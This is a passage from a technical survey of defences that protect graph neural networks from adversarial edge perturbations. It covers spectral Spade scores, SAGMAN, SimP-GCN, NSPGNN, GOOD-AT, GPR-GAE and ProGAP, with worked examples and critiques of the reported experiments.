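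*SPADE* tested the eigenvalue on image classifiers with different amounts of adversarial training. With $k=10$ nearest neighbours, the eigenvalue fell from 42 to 33 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and from 432 to 79 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) as the training got stronger. On MNIST, ranking the models by eigenvalue put some in the wrong order when $k$ was below 10, but none at $k=20$.

### From the eigenvalue to a score for each edge

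To find the edges responsible, *SPADE* takes the $s$ largest eigenvalues $\zeta_1\ge\dots\ge\zeta_s$ of $L_Y^+L_X$ with their eigenvectors and uses them as coordinates. The Spade score of an edge in $X$ is the squared distance between its endpoints:

$$\text{Spade}(p,q)=\|V_s^\top e_{pq}\|^2=\sum_{i=1}^{s}\zeta_i\,\big(v_i(p)-v_i(q)\big)^2,\qquad V_s=\left[v_1\sqrt{\zeta_1},\dots,v_s\sqrt{\zeta_s}\right].$$

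Edges with high scores connect pairs that the model pulls apart. On the standard MNIST model, the 100 edges with the highest scores had an average distortion of 6.6, compared with 3.1 for 100 random edges. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 11.4 and 6.8. These distortions used shortest-path distances in $Y$ instead of resistances.

*Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* applies the score to a graph that the defender already has, in four steps:

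1. Train a GNN on the observed graph and take each node's values in the last hidden layer, just before the output layer.
2. Build a kNN graph $Y$ from these values, using approximate search on large datasets.
3. Take the observed graph as $X$ and compute the Spade score of each of its edges.
4. Delete a fixed share of the edges, starting with the highest scores, and give the GNN the pruned graph.

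The third step differs from *SPADE*, where $X$ is also a kNN graph. Wang has to use the observed graph as $X$ because the method scores that graph's edges.

### The six-node graph with a clean output graph

The method works best when the attack has not affected $Y$ at all. Let $Y$ be the clean six-node graph, and let $X$ be the same graph plus the false edge a–f. Writing $e$ for $e_{af}$, the two Laplacians differ by a single term, $L_X=L_Y+ee^\top$. For any pattern $v$ that sums to zero,

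$$L_Y^+L_Xv=v+(e^\top v)\,L_Y^+e.$$

If $v$ has the same value at a and f, the second term vanishes and the eigenvalue is 1. This accounts for four of the five nonconstant eigenvectors. The fifth is $v=L_Y^+e$, which gives the voltages in the clean graph when one ampere enters at a and leaves at f. Its eigenvalue is

$$1+e^\top L_Y^+e=1+R_Y(a,f)=1+\tfrac73=\tfrac{10}3.$$

The voltages at a through f are 7/6, 5/6, 1/2, −1/2, −5/6 and −7/6. The drop is 7/3 across a–f, 1 across c–d and 2/3 across a–c. If the eigenvector is scaled so that $v^\top L_Yv=1$, each edge's score is 10/7 times its squared drop.

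| Edge | Distance in X | Distance in Y | Distortion | Spade score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a–f (false) | 0.70 | 2.33 | 3.33 | 7.78 |
| c–d (true bridge) | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| a–c, d–f | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| a–b, b–c, d–e, e–f | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1.05 | 0.16 |

The false edge has by far the highest score, and its distortion equals the top eigenvalue, so *SPADE*'s bound is exact here. The method also uses the information in $Y$ to separate a–f from c–d, which no score based on the observed edges alone can do.

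The share of edges to delete still matters. Deleting one of the observed graph's eight edges removes only a–f, but deleting two also removes the true bridge and splits the graph. Deleting a fixed share also removes true edges when there has been no attack.

The size of the scores depends on how the eigenvectors are scaled, which the published formula does not specify. Giving the eigenvector unit length would roughly halve every score in the table without changing their order. With several eigenvectors, the scaling changes their relative influence and can change the order. According to a theorem in *SPADE*, the score of an edge that aligns with a single top eigenvector is proportional to the cube of its distortion. The factor of proportionality depends on the scale of the eigenvector and varies between edges, because it includes the edge's resistance in $X$. With the scaling used here, the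 score of such an edge is its resistance in $X$ times the square of its distortion, which gives $0.70\times3.33^2=7.78$.

### The kNN graph must be connected

If $Y$ is disconnected, the resistance between its pieces is infinite, and so is the distortion of any observed edge that joins them. The eigenvalue formula requires every pattern with zero roughness on $Y$ to have zero roughness on $X$ too. A pattern that takes a different constant value on each piece of $Y$ violates this requirement if $X$ has an edge between pieces. The pseudoinverse drops such patterns, so software still returns finite scores, but they don't reflect the separation.

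Suppose the network separates the two classes so well that with $k=2$, $Y$ consists of two unconnected triangles. The observed graph still has both c–d and a–f. The top eigenvalue is now 5/3, and its eigenvector takes the values 1, 0, −1, 1, 0 and −1 from a to f. The false edge a–f should have had an infinite score, but it scores 0.56, the same as c–d and the true triangle edges a–c and d–f.

A good classifier tends to separate its classes, so its output graph can easily be disconnected. *SPADE* chose $k$ to keep its graphs connected and left out CIFAR-10 models at two stronger levels of adversarial training because their output graphs were not connected. A defender can raise $k$ until $Y$ is connected, or add a few edges between the pieces.

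A larger $k$ has its own drawback, because it can make false edges harder to detect. In a large kNN graph, even two distant nodes with 20 neighbours each have a resistance of only about 1/20 + 1/20 = 0.1, unless a bottleneck separates them. If a false edge between them were the only difference between $X$ and such a $Y$, it would raise the top eigenvalue only from 1 to about 1.1. The score is therefore most useful for false edges that cross a bottleneck in the hidden layer, as edges between well-separated classes do.

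Hubs can also outweigh false edges. Taking $S$ to be a single node shows that the top eigenvalue is at least that node's degree in $X$ divided by its degree in $Y$. A paper with 100 citation links and 20 neighbours in $Y$ pushes the eigenvalue to 5 or more without any attack. The corresponding eigenvector can concentrate on that paper, which gives its true edges high scores.

Normalised Laplacians reduce this effect. *SEA* (Wang, 2025), a companion paper that turns the same score into an attack, uses them. But the smoothest pattern of a normalised Laplacian is proportional to the square roots of the degrees, which generally differ between $X$ and $Y$. The condition on zero-roughness patterns then fails even if both graphs are connected, so *SPADE*'s bound no longer applies as stated.

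### When the network has learned from the attack

In the six-node example, the output graph was clean. But under poisoning, the defender has only the observed graph to train the first GNN on, so the network meant to expose the false edges is trained on them. Message passing also moves the endpoints of a false edge closer together. In the one-feature example at the start, the false edge reduces the distance between a and f after one layer from 1.92 to 1.08.

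If the network absorbs the false edge a–f completely, $Y$ contains it too. Then $L_Y=L_X$ and every nonzero eigenvalue of $L_Y^+L_X$ equals 1. Any direction can serve as the "top" eigenvector, so a score based on a few eigenvectors is arbitrary. A score based on all of them equals the effective resistance in the observed graph. This is 0.70 for both a–f and c–d and between 0.53 and 0.63 for the other edges, so the score no longer singles out the false edge. The eigenvalues would also all be 1 if there had been no attack and the network had reproduced the clean graph, so the defender cannot tell the two situations apart.

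Partial absorption is less damaging in a graph this small. If a–f appears in $Y$ with half the weight of a true edge, the top eigenvalue falls from 3.33 to 1.54 and the score of a–f falls from 7.78 to 1.66. The other scores shrink by the same factor, so a–f still ranks first. But in a real graph, the false edge competes with thousands of other differences between the observed graph and the kNN graph.

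The circularity is worst for attacks like Metattack, which do most of their harm through the GNN's learned weights. Under evasion, the weights are clean, but the hidden layer still mixes a with f if the defender computes it on the attacked graph. Computing it on the clean graph avoids this, but a defender who has the clean graph can find the added edges by comparing the two graphs.

The measure can also mislead when the data it uses are corrupted, as results on images show. *SPADE* compared standard classifiers with versions trained by AugMix, a method that makes them more robust to noise and blur. On clean images, the AugMix versions had lower top eigenvalues, as they should. On corrupted images, they had higher ones for all four networks, for instance 61 against 40 for AllConv. These results concern whole models rather than single edges.

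A defender could avoid this circularity by training the first network on features alone, so that false edges cannot influence $Y$. The score would then depend on how informative the features are, as in early purifiers that compared features directly.

### The test on CiteSeer

The introduction to Wang's pruning paper names three GNNs and three datasets, but the results cover only a two-layer GCN on CiteSeer. The observed graph was clean, with 3,327 nodes and 4,552 edges. Wang trained a GCN on it, scored the edges and deleted the highest-scoring 20 percent, about 910 edges. A GCN trained on the pruned graph reached 66.2 percent accuracy, compared with 68.4 percent on the full graph.

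Wang then attacked both models. For every test node that the original GCN classified correctly, the attack added an edge to the closest node of a different class that it wasn't already linked to, measuring distance in the GCN's hidden layer. The attack could add at most 678 edges, or 14.9 percent of the original number, so budgets of 15 percent and above all give the same result. Wang added the same edges to both graphs without retraining either model. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

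| Edges added | Original graph | Pruned graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 66.2 |
| 5% | 67.6 | 66.3 |
| 10% | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| 15% or more | 66.2 | 66.3 |

Wang concludes that pruning substantially improves robustness, because the pruned model's accuracy barely changes under attack. But without an attack, the pruned model is 2.2 points less accurate than the unpruned one, and it stays behind until the attack reaches full strength. Even then, it leads by only 0.1 points, or one of the 1,000 test nodes in the standard CiteSeer split.

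More importantly, the test does not involve purification, because Wang added the attack edges after pruning and the method never had to find them. The experiment measures how a GCN trained on a pruned graph responds to new edges. Wang also trained the first network on clean data, so the circularity described above could not arise.

The method also probably wouldn't have found these edges. The attack joins nodes that are close in the hidden layer, but the Spade score is high for edges whose endpoints are far apart there. Many of the attack edges would probably link near neighbours in $Y$ and get low scores, so pruning would keep them.

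The attack was also aimed at the original GCN. The pruned model has different weights and a different hidden layer, so the attack edges may no longer join each target to its closest node of another class. Some of the apparent robustness may be due to the attack transferring poorly. An attack chosen separately for the pruned model would settle this.

The reported accuracies add further uncertainty. Wang took the best test accuracy over 200 epochs (passes through the training data). This uses the test labels to choose the model, which tends to inflate the result. *SEA* gives an idea of how much, reporting a clean accuracy of 70.0 percent for a GCN of the same design, chosen in the same way, but only 682 correctly classified test nodes (68.2 percent). The clean accuracies in the two papers, 68.4 and 70.0 percent, also differ by more than most of the effects in the table.

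#### Comparison with random deletion

The pruning paper doesn't compare Spade pruning with deleting 20 percent of the edges at random, so we can't tell whether the Spade score matters or whether deleting any 20 percent would have the same effect. In a similar test that Wang reports in *SEA*, also on CiteSeer, deleting 20 percent of the edges at random lowered a GCN's accuracy by 2.1 points, almost the same as the 2.2 points lost with Spade pruning. If the highest-scoring edges were mostly harmful or useless, deleting them should lower accuracy less than deleting random ones. The comparison is loose, because Wang did not retrain the GCN after deleting edges, and deleting only 5 percent at random also lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which suggests a good deal of noise.

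*SEA* also tested deleting the lowest-scoring edges, and these results support the score better. At every budget from 5 to 30 percent, this lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points more than random deletion did. At 20 percent, accuracy fell by 4.0 points. A GCN therefore seems to rely on low-scoring edges, so low scores are a reasonable guide to which edges to keep. The results do not show that an attacker added the highest-scoring edges.

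In a second attack, *SEA* added edges between nodes of different classes that were as far apart as possible in the Spade coordinates. Adding 682 of them lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, compared with 2.2 points for the 678 edges in the pruning paper. Spade pruning should find these edges most easily, so they would have been a natural test of the defence, but Wang did not run it.

A loss of 2.2 points is also fairly large for removing a fifth of the edges. *Scaffold* (Das, Navuluru and colleagues, 2026) deletes edges to save memory and time. It starts with a set of edges that keeps the graph connected, then restores the deleted edges whose endpoints would otherwise be linked only by long or crowded routes. Models trained on graphs that each kept half of the edges came within one point of the full graph's performance on 16 of 19 datasets. Part of this may come from a version that combines several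 of these thinner graphs at prediction time. CiteSeer is also hard for any method to prune, because its nodes have fewer than three neighbours on average. Still, the result suggests that Spade pruning could preserve more accuracy if it took account of the routes that remain.

### Setting aside nodes instead of edges

In *Improving Graph Neural Network Training, Defense and Hypergraph Partitioning via Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, Wang (2024) also uses the score to defend a GNN by setting aside vulnerable nodes. A node's score is the average Spade score of its edges in $X$, which here is a kNN graph of the raw features, so the attacker's edges do not affect it. The defence sets aside the 5 percent of nodes with the highest scores, then trains a GNN on the remaining nodes and the edges among them, and uses it to classify the remaining nodes. Each node set aside then takes the label of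 the remaining node with which it "shares the largest number of connections". This phrase is unclear, since two nodes in an ordinary graph have at most one edge between them, but it may refer to shared neighbours.

This test used Metattack and Nettack, unlike the CiteSeer pruning test. The table gives percentage accuracy on Cora, first without the defence and then with it.

| Model | Metattack | Nettack |
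|---|---|---|
| GCN | 56.3 / 66.5 | 62.4 / 74.8 |
| GAT | 42.3 / 66.5 | 70.0 / 81.9 |
| GPR-GNN | 69.4 / 76.6 | 60.3 / 67.8 |

GAT is a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. On CiteSeer, the gains were between 5 and 12 points. These are large for a method that sets aside only one node in twenty, but two problems make them hard to interpret.

The source of $Y$ is unclear. Wang obtains the hidden layer by running the model in its "standard (benign) setting". If this means training on the clean graph, the defender needs data that is unavailable after poisoning. If it means ordinary training on the observed graph, the false edges can still influence $Y$, although they no longer influence $X$.

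The baselines are also inconsistent. The defended GPR-GNN has a clean accuracy of 81.8 percent on Cora in the Metattack results but 68.6 percent in the Nettack results, although the clean graph should be the same. For the undefended GCN on CiteSeer, the two figures are 70.8 and 64.0 percent. These differences are similar in size to many of the reported gains, and Wang does not explain them or report the spread over repeated runs.

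In the same paper, Wang also does the opposite with high-scoring nodes, keeping the 80 percent of training nodes with the highest scores and dropping the rest to speed up training. After five epochs on PubMed, a GCN trained on this subset reached 80.8 percent accuracy, compared with 66.7 percent for one trained on all the training nodes. The result illustrates that a high score marks a node as sensitive but not necessarily harmful, although five epochs show only how fast a model learns at first.

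### SAGMAN: a problem with the raw graph

The strongest evidence against using the observed graph as $X$ comes from SAGMAN, the stability framework of Cheng and colleagues. It scores each node with the same kind of average but builds both graphs differently. For $X$, it joins the node features to coordinates from the Laplacian eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, builds a kNN graph from the result and spectrally sparsifies it. For $Y$, it does the same with the GNN's output probabilities.

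Cheng and colleagues used the scores to select the 1 percent of nodes in Cora expected to be most stable and the 1 percent expected to be least stable, then attacked both groups with Nettack. They measured stability by the cosine similarity between a node's output before and after the attack, where 1 means the output kept its direction. If the scores are useful, similarity should be higher in the group expected to be stable.

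| Nettack level | Raw graph as X: stable / unstable | SAGMAN's graph as X: stable / unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.84 / 0.93 | 0.98 / 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.81 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.81 |

With the raw graph, the supposedly stable nodes changed more than the supposedly unstable ones at every level. Cheng and colleagues explain that the score is meaningful only if the data lie near a low-dimensional surface, which may not be true of a raw graph with its features. The groups are small, about 25 nodes each, and the paper doesn't report the spread.

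Plain kNN graphs did not work either. Without the sparsification step, stable and unstable nodes had the same similarity, 0.89 under an attack that rewires edges using the class labels and 0.96 under random noise in the features. Wang's pruning method uses the raw graph for $X$ and a plain kNN graph for $Y$, so it makes both choices that failed here. These tests show that the score depends heavily on how one builds the two graphs, and that its theory alone does not guarantee a useful ranking. They do not prove that Wang's edge ranking is wrong, because they ranked nodes by stability and did not try to identify false edges.

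Scores computed with SAGMAN's own graphs were informative. Cheng and colleagues ran two attacks, Nettack and the gradient-based FGA, on 40 target nodes in Cora. When they chose the nodes by SAGMAN score, both attacks succeeded on 97.5 percent of them. With targets recommended by Nettack's own procedure, the success rates were 72.5 and 85 percent. Differences across a whole graph are smaller. On PubMed with strong feature noise, a measure of change in the output probabilities was 0.43 for the most stable fifth of the nodes, 0.56 for the middle three fifths and 0.59 for the least stable fifth.

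#### Defending by adding edges

Unlike Wang, who deletes edges, Cheng and colleagues add the bridge-like edges described earlier. They divide SAGMAN's graph $X$ into clusters and insert only the edges between clusters into the original graph. They warn that replacing the whole graph with $X$ could reduce accuracy because $X$ is denser.

They tested this against evasion attacks on the nodes that SAGMAN rated least stable. The table gives the error rate before and after the Nettack attack, when the selected nodes made up 1 or 20 percent of the graph.

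| | Without added edges | With added edges |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, 1% | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Cora, 20% | 0.02 / 0.92 | 0.08 / 0.08 |
| CiteSeer, 1% | 0.00 / 0.76 | 0.09 / 0.42 |
| CiteSeer, 20% | 0.03 / 0.85 | 0.08 / 0.28 |

The added edges prevented almost all of the damage on Cora and more than half of it on CiteSeer, although they caused some errors before the attack. They had a similar effect against a second attack, IG-attack, lowering the error rate after the attack on Cora from between 0.81 and 0.96 to at most 0.04. One likely reason is that a false neighbour has less influence on a node that has many others. Nettack does not account for how the defender chose the new edges, so an attacker who knows the method might do better.

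In another experiment, the attack targeted CiteSeer as a whole, with budgets from 25 to 550 edges. The error rate of an undefended GCN rose from 29.7 percent at the smallest budget to 43.0 percent at the largest. With SAGMAN's added edges, it rose from 28.1 to 28.4 percent, slightly better than the 28.1 to 29.2 percent of GOOD-AT, a defence based on trained edge detectors. Combining the two methods gave the lowest error rates, from 26.8 to 27.0 percent.

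Both defences draw on *SPADE*'s theory, but they treat links between clusters in opposite ways. In the six-node graph, Wang's method would delete c–d right after a–f, while SAGMAN would add more links like c–d. Experiments so far support SAGMAN better, but only for evasion, where the defender can choose the new edges before the attack. Under poisoning, the defender must compute the clusters and the new edges from a graph that already contains the attacker's changes.

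## Using two graphs at once, and trained edge detectors

GARNET and Spade pruning both use a fixed formula to decide which edges a GNN receives. One alternative is to build additional graphs from the similarity between nodes and learn during training how much weight to give each graph. Another is to train a separate model on examples of true and false edges.

### SimP-GCN: a feature graph beside the observed graph

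Jin, Derr and colleagues (2020), in *Node Similarity Preserving Graph Convolutional Networks*, link each node to the 20 nodes with the most similar features, measured by cosine similarity. Their model, SimP-GCN, uses this feature graph together with the observed one. In layer $l$, it replaces the GCN's mixing matrix with

$$P^{(l)}=s^{(l)}*\hat A+\big(1-s^{(l)}\big)*\hat A_f.$$

Here $\hat A$ is the normalised observed graph with self-loops, and $\hat A_f$ is the normalised feature graph. The vector $s^{(l)}$ holds a score between 0 and 1 for each node, and $*$ multiplies each node's row by its score. A small trained function computes the score from the node's current description, so a node with unhelpful neighbours can rely more on the feature graph. The model also learns how much weight to give each node's own features. It is also trained to predict from the hidden layer how similar two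 nodes' features are, which discourages the layers from losing differences that the features contain.

The two graphs carry very different information. When each node had three feature neighbours, only 4 percent of the feature graph's edges on Cora were also citation links. Simply adding the two graphs lowered a GCN's accuracy on clean Cora from 81.3 to 79.1 percent, while SimP-GCN reached 82.8 percent. SimP-GCN's gain over a GCN was much larger on Wisconsin, a heterophilous graph of 251 web pages. A GCN reached 45.9 percent there, a GCN on the feature graph alone reached 81.4 percent, and SimP-GCN reached 85.5 percent.

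SimP-GCN reduces the weight of false edges but doesn't remove them, because a node's score applies equally to all its observed edges. In the attacked six-node graph, with the feature +1 on a, b and c and −1 on d, e and f, one GCN layer gives node a the value 0.54. A feature graph with two neighbours per node consists of the two triangles and gives node a the value 1. A score of 0.5 averages these values to 0.77. The false edge a–f and the true edges a–b and a–c all still count at half their weight.

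The scores that SimP-GCN learned on Cora ranged from 0.44 to 0.71 in the first layer but from 0.98 to 1.00 in the second. If training on a poisoned graph produces similar scores, false edges have almost their full effect in the second layer.

Even so, the feature graph helped against poisoning. Jin and colleagues used Metattack to change up to 25 percent of the edges in Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. SimP-GCN did better than GCN-Jaccard at every attack level and about as well as Pro-GNN. The attack did not change the node features, which favours any method that builds its second graph from them.

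### NSPGNN: similar neighbourhoods instead of similar features

Feature similarity is a poor guide to false edges in a heterophilous graph, where most true edges also join dissimilar nodes. *Universally Robust Graph Neural Networks by Preserving Neighbor Similarity* (Zhu, Ai and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks on Squirrel raised the share of edges within classes, the opposite of what happens in citation graphs. On attacked Chameleon, true and false edges had nearly the same distribution of feature similarity. They separated much better when compared by the features of their endpoints' neighbours, given by the rows of $AX$ for direct neighbours and $A^2X$ for neighbours two steps away. At five or ten steps the separation disappeared, because so much averaging makes all nodes look alike.

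Zhu and colleagues also offer a proof that attackers prefer to link nodes with dissimilar neighbourhoods. They show that the change in the attacker's loss is proportional to

$$-\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j^\top,\qquad K=A^\tau X(A^\tau X)^\top,$$

where $\tau$ is the number of steps and $\delta_i$ is node $i$'s prediction error divided by a power of its degree. But the derivation keeps the graph fixed and follows one training step of the model's weights, so it does not give the effect of adding an edge. The measured similarities are better evidence.

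Even these cannot hold for every heterophilous graph. In the earlier dating network example, every edge joins a man, whose neighbours are all women, and a woman, whose neighbours are all men. If the features reflect gender, true edges join nodes with dissimilar neighbourhoods, while a false edge between two men joins nodes with similar ones. Deleting edges between nodes with dissimilar neighbourhoods would then remove true edges and keep the false one.

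Zhu and colleagues' model, NSPGNN, avoids this problem by building new graphs instead of deleting edges. It links each node to those with the most similar neighbourhoods, which in the dating network joins men to men and women to women. These links help predict gender, although none of them exists in the clean graph. NSPGNN therefore needs nodes of the same class to have similar neighbourhoods, whether or not they are linked.

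NSPGNN builds two such "positive" kNN graphs, one from $AX$ and one from $A^2X$, and two "negative" graphs that link each node to the nodes least similar to it. Each layer averages features over the positive graphs and subtracts them over the negative graphs, with learned weights. NSPGNN uses the observed graph only to compute $AX$ and $A^2X$, so in this respect it is closer to GARNET than to SimP-GCN. False edges can still affect the result through these two matrices.

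NSPGNN is the only one of the five methods in this section whose published experiments include GARNET as a baseline. The table gives percentage accuracy on the clean graph and after Minmax changed 25 percent of the edges. Minmax is a poisoning attack on the whole graph.

| | Chameleon | Squirrel | Crocodile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPRGNN | 71.0 / 38.4 | 51.3 / 30.5 | 63.2 / 46.0 |
| GARNET | 67.7 / 47.8 | 47.8 / 33.2 | 68.5 / 60.8 |
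| NSPGNN | 73.8 / 53.1 | 62.2 / 41.5 | 72.0 / 59.4 |

NSPGNN leads clearly on Chameleon and Squirrel, but GARNET is slightly ahead on Crocodile under attack. With 20 percent of the edges changed by Metattack, NSPGNN led GARNET by 63.5 to 55.1 percent on Chameleon and by 51.2 to 38.1 percent on Squirrel. Zhu and colleagues report relative gains, so their 25 percent gain on Squirrel under the strongest Minmax attack is a lead of 8.3 percentage points. Most of that lead comes from the positive graphs, since NSPGNN still reached 39.6 percent without the negative ones.

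There are two reasons to discount NSPGNN's lead over GARNET. First, GARNET does worse than plain GPRGNN on clean Squirrel here but did better in Deng and colleagues' experiments, so the set-ups must differ considerably. Second, Zhu and colleagues used the versions of Chameleon and Squirrel with duplicate nodes. Two nodes with the same neighbours have identical rows in $AX$, so NSPGNN links duplicates first, as GARNET does. It is unknown how much the duplicates contribute to either method's accuracy.

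NSPGNN outperformed GCN-Jaccard and Pro-GNN in separate comparisons, on both heterophilous and homophilous graphs. The attackers did not take its neighbour graphs into account. An attacker who did could choose false edges that make neighbourhoods in different classes look alike.

### GOOD-AT: learning from an attacker's edges

An attacker can get around a defence that recognises false edges by a fixed property, and *GPromptShield* (2026) notes that most existing defences are of this kind. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, therefore train neural networks to find the differences themselves. Their method, GOOD-AT, has five steps:

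1. Train a two-layer GCN on the clean graph and keep its weights fixed.
2. Attack the clean graph with PGD, a gradient attack that computes a probability of flipping each edge and samples from the result.
3. Describe every edge by the GCN's outputs and the raw features at both endpoints.
4. Train a small neural network, the detector, to distinguish the original edges from those that PGD added.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 to obtain several detectors. At test time, delete every edge that at least one of them flags, then classify the nodes with the GCN from step 1.

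The released code, *GOOD-AT*, uses 20 detectors and changes 30 percent of the edges to create training examples. It uses the same settings for every attack strength, so the defender does not have to guess how strong the attack will be.

Deleting an edge when any one detector flags it makes it harder for a false edge to survive, but it also deletes every true edge that any detector flags by mistake. If each of 20 detectors wrongly flagged a different 1 percent of the true edges, the defence would delete a fifth of them. Li and colleagues found that adding detectors did not lower accuracy on clean Cora, where it was 84.5 percent with five detectors and 85.3 percent with 20. On clean CiteSeer, however, Lee and Park found that GOOD-AT was less accurate than a plain GCN, at 68.1 percent compared with 71.5 percent.

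To test GOOD-AT against evasion, Li and colleagues reused attacks that Mujkanovic and colleagues had designed for other defences. They scored each model by the area between its accuracy curve and the accuracy of a model that ignores edges, with 0 meaning it did no better than ignoring edges. A GCN that lost no accuracy would score 0.61 on Cora. GOOD-AT scored 0.54 to 0.58 across the sets of attacks, compared with 0.34 to 0.51 for GCN-Jaccard and 0.02 to 0.35 for GCN-SVD, the truncated SVD defence. The 0.02 came from the attack designed for GCN-SVD.

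Li and colleagues then wrote two attacks against GOOD-AT. The first runs PGD as usual but discards any sampled edge that a detector flags and draws another. The second adds the detectors' scores to the attacker's loss, which steers PGD away from edges they would flag. On Cora, with 15 percent of the edges changed, the accuracies were:

| Defence and attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary PGD | 66.4 |
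| GOOD-AT, ordinary PGD | 81.6 |
| GOOD-AT, PGD with resampling | 76.5 |
| GOOD-AT, PGD with detector scores in the loss | 78.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that attackers face a trade-off, because edges that look ordinary enough to escape detection do less damage. The result fits this explanation, but two attacks can't establish a general limit. The resampling attack uses the detectors only after it has finished optimising, so a better search might find edges that are both hidden and harmful. The size of the drop is also uncertain. In another experiment with 20 detectors, the same paper reports that GOOD-AT's accuracy under PGD at the same budget is 76.8 percent instead of 81.6. That difference is about as large as the effect of either adapted attack.

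GOOD-AT needs a clean graph, so Li and colleagues use a different method against poisoning. They observed that attackers mostly change edges around the training nodes. On Cora, 99 percent of Metattack's changes at a 5 percent budget touched a training node, compared with 19 percent of clean edges. Their defence first trains a model on features alone and uses its most confident predictions as labels for some test nodes. It then cuts the edges between training and test nodes and trains the GNN on the test nodes with those labels.

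This defence scored 0.45 to 0.47 against poisoning attacks on Cora, higher than GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD in nearly every case. An attacker can bypass it by spreading changes over the whole graph, but this weakens the attack. When Li and colleagues made Metattack spread its changes this way at a budget of 20 percent, an undefended GCN's accuracy rose from 60.3 to 66.8 percent. This result doesn't show how well the defence withstands the weaker attack.

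### GPR-GAE: learning to repair random damage

Lee and Park's purifier, GPR-GAE, learns from random changes to the graph and needs neither class labels nor an attack algorithm. Each training round adds 1.5 random false edges for every true one, hides 20 percent of all edges, and gives the remaining edges random weights that differ by up to a factor of three. GPR-GAE learns to score the original edges high and the added ones low.

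The score of an edge depends on descriptions of both endpoints at several scales. GPR-GAE first transforms the features into a matrix $H_0$, then computes

$$H_k=\sum_{m=0}^{k}\gamma_{k,m}\,A_{\text{norm}}^{\,m}H_0,\qquad k=1,\dots,7.$$

The term $A_{\text{norm}}^{\,m}H_0$ brings in information along walks of $m$ steps. Training sets the coefficients $\gamma_{k,m}$, which can be negative, so a filter can suppress immediate neighbours and emphasise those two steps away. GPR-GAE places $H_0$ and the seven filtered versions side by side. Ordinary message passing makes the endpoints of a false edge more alike, so the edge is harder to detect. $H_0$ uses no edges, so an edge attack cannot change it. When Lee and Park replaced the filters with a two-layer GCN, the purifier performed poorly under attack.

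At test time, GPR-GAE scores every edge in the attacked graph, uses the scores as new edge weights and runs again on the reweighted graph. It stops after five passes, or earlier if the weights have almost stopped changing. A suspicious edge has less influence on the second pass than on the first. The classifier receives the final weights without a cutoff, so a doubtful edge can keep a small weight instead of being removed. Lee and Park found that a single pass with a cutoff gave better accuracy on clean data but lost much more accuracy under attack.

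They also prove that the repeated passes settle on a stable graph if the purifier is a contraction, meaning it always brings two different input graphs closer together. Across 100 random pairs of damaged graphs, the largest ratio of output distance to input distance was between 0.28 and 0.46, depending on the dataset. At a ratio of 0.4, five passes would shrink the distance to the stable graph to about 1 percent of its starting value. But random pairs may miss the worst case, and the stable graph need not be the clean one, since a purifier that returned the same wrong graph for every input would also converge.

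Lee and Park tested GPR-GAE against evasion, and kept the test nodes out of training so that it could not memorise their edges. They attacked with PR-BCD, using full knowledge of the purifier and classifier, and tried eight loss functions to find the strongest attack. At the largest attack budget on Cora, the accuracy of a plain GCN fell from 79.4 to 29.3 percent, while that of a GCN with GPR-GAE fell from 79.4 to 61.3 percent. The best adversarially trained model in the comparison had 48.5 percent accuracy under attack.

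Lee and Park did not adapt their attacks to the older purifiers, because gradients cannot pass through yes-or-no edge deletions and each purifier would need its own attack. For this comparison, they attacked a plain GCN and tested every defence against the same edge changes. The table gives accuracy in percent on the clean graph, then at attack budgets of 0.25 and 0.5.

| | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD | GOOD-AT | GPR-GAE |
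|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 71.5 / 40.0 / 25.3 | 69.8 / 50.4 / 40.6 | 66.7 / 59.8 / 46.7 | 68.1 / 60.8 / 56.6 | 71.2 / 68.7 / 66.4 |
| PubMed | 75.1 / 37.1 / 24.1 | 74.3 / 46.4 / 36.0 | 70.7 / 68.0 / 61.4 | 73.0 / 70.5 / 68.9 | 75.1 / 73.5 / 72.0 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 70.8 / 43.1 / 33.1 | 67.6 / 43.9 / 35.0 | out of memory | out of memory | 69.1 / 49.2 / 42.3 |

On the two smaller graphs, both trained purifiers beat both fixed ones under attack, and GPR-GAE lost almost nothing on clean data. But on ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of 169,000 nodes, it lost 27 points at the larger attack budget. An adapted attack on that graph would have needed too much memory, which Lee and Park suggest could count as an advantage. The advantage is weak, since an attacker could compute the edges on an approximation of the purifier that needs less memory.

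### ProGAP: a detector trained on another graph

ProGAP moves the need for clean data to another graph. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, train its detector on a clean source graph, such as PubMed or a network of products, using PGD edges as the false examples. The detector's score for an edge between $u$ and $v$ is

$$d_{uv}=\alpha\,t_{uv}+(1-\alpha)\,s_{uv}.$$

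A small network computes $t_{uv}$ from the same kind of edge description that GOOD-AT uses, and $s_{uv}$ is the cosine similarity of the two nodes' features. Training also sets the balance $\alpha$. ProGAP deletes edges with low scores.

ProGAP keeps the detector's weights fixed on the graph to be defended and adapts the input by adding learned vectors, called prompts, to the features of likely target nodes. It uses two prompts, one for nodes in sparsely connected surroundings and one for nodes whose surroundings contain many dissimilar neighbours. ProGAP trains the prompts together with the classifier, using the known labels and some confident predictions from a features-only model.

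Most of the defence comes from the detector. With 25 percent of Cora's edges changed by Metattack, ProGAP reached 77.4 percent. It reached 65.7 percent without the cosine similarity and 62.8 percent without the trained part of the score. Removing either prompt lowered the result by less than three points. ProGAP therefore depends heavily on the kind of feature similarity that GCN-Jaccard uses, although it learns how much weight to give that similarity.

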